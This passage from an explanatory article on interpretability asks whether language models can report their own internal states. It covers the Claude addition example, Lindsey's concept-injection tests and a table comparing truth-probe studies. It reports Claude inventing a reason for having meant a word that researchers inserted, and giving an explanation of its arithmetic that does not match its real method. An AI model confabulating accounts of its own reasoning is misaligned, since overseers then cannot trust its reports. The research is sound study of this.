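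### Can models report their own internal states?

Reading a model's internal states would be easier if the model could describe them. Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that it could, because training rewards a reasonable answer to "What do you believe?" whether or not the model examines its own activations to find one.

An example from Anthropic in 2025 supports this doubt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the total while another worked out that the last digit was 5. Asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as schools teach. The sum was correct, but the explanation came from what people write about addition and didn't match the method the model had used. Similarly, Freedman and Toni's models often misjudged the reasons for their choices.

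Later that year Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, tested self-reports more directly. He recorded the pattern of activations that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to Claude's activations in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether Claude noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings. In some successful cases, it reported an injected thought before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

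In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had also added the concept of bread to Claude's earlier activations, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word and to invent a reason. That claim was false, since Lindsey had chosen the word, but Claude's answer did depend partly on an internal state and not only on the text.

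A model's reports about its internal states are sometimes causally connected to those states, but they aren't reliable enough to replace probes and interventions. But poor self-reports aren't strong evidence that a model lacks ordinary beliefs, since a hiker can believe that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain without knowing how her brain stores that belief.

### Comparing the evidence

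To show in this way that a model believes the mountain sentence, researchers would need to find an internal state that covers as wide a range of subjects as the general truth direction does and controls behaviour as clearly as Othello-GPT's representation of the board does.

| Evidence | What the researchers measured | Models | Did they show that the model used the state? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
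| Early truth probes (Levinstein and Herrmann) | Whether probes still work on negated statements | LLaMA 30B | Not tested | What the probes had detected |
| Probes at every layer (Poulis and colleagues) | Truth of statements about cities and arithmetic | Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters | Not tested | Whether the states affect what the models say |
| General and specific truth directions (Ying and colleagues) | Five kinds of truth, and several kinds of lying | Mainly Llama 3.3 70B, with steering on Llama 3.1 8B | Weakly for specific directions; the general one made answers slightly worse | Whether any general truth state guides output |
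| Othello-GPT (Li and colleagues) | The contents of each square | A 25-million-parameter network | Yes, by editing single squares | Whether large models represent everyday situations as reliably |
| Facts implanted by training (Slocum and colleagues) | Use of the claim, resistance to challenge and truth-probe readings | Mainly Llama 3.3 70B | The claims affected behaviour, but nobody edited the internal state | Whether the state the probe reads causes the behaviour |
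| Facts placed in the prompt (Sutradhar and Roger) | Use of the claim, and internal signs of "false" | Mainly Qwen3 8B | As above | Whether the model believes the claim or only goes along with it |
| Hidden knowledge (Gekhman and colleagues) | Ranking of right answers above wrong ones | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B | No; some answers never reached the output | How much of the knowledge comes from the probe's own training |
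| Self-reports (Lindsey) | Whether the model notices a concept added to its activations | Claude models | Yes, but only some of the time | When a model's reports can be trusted |
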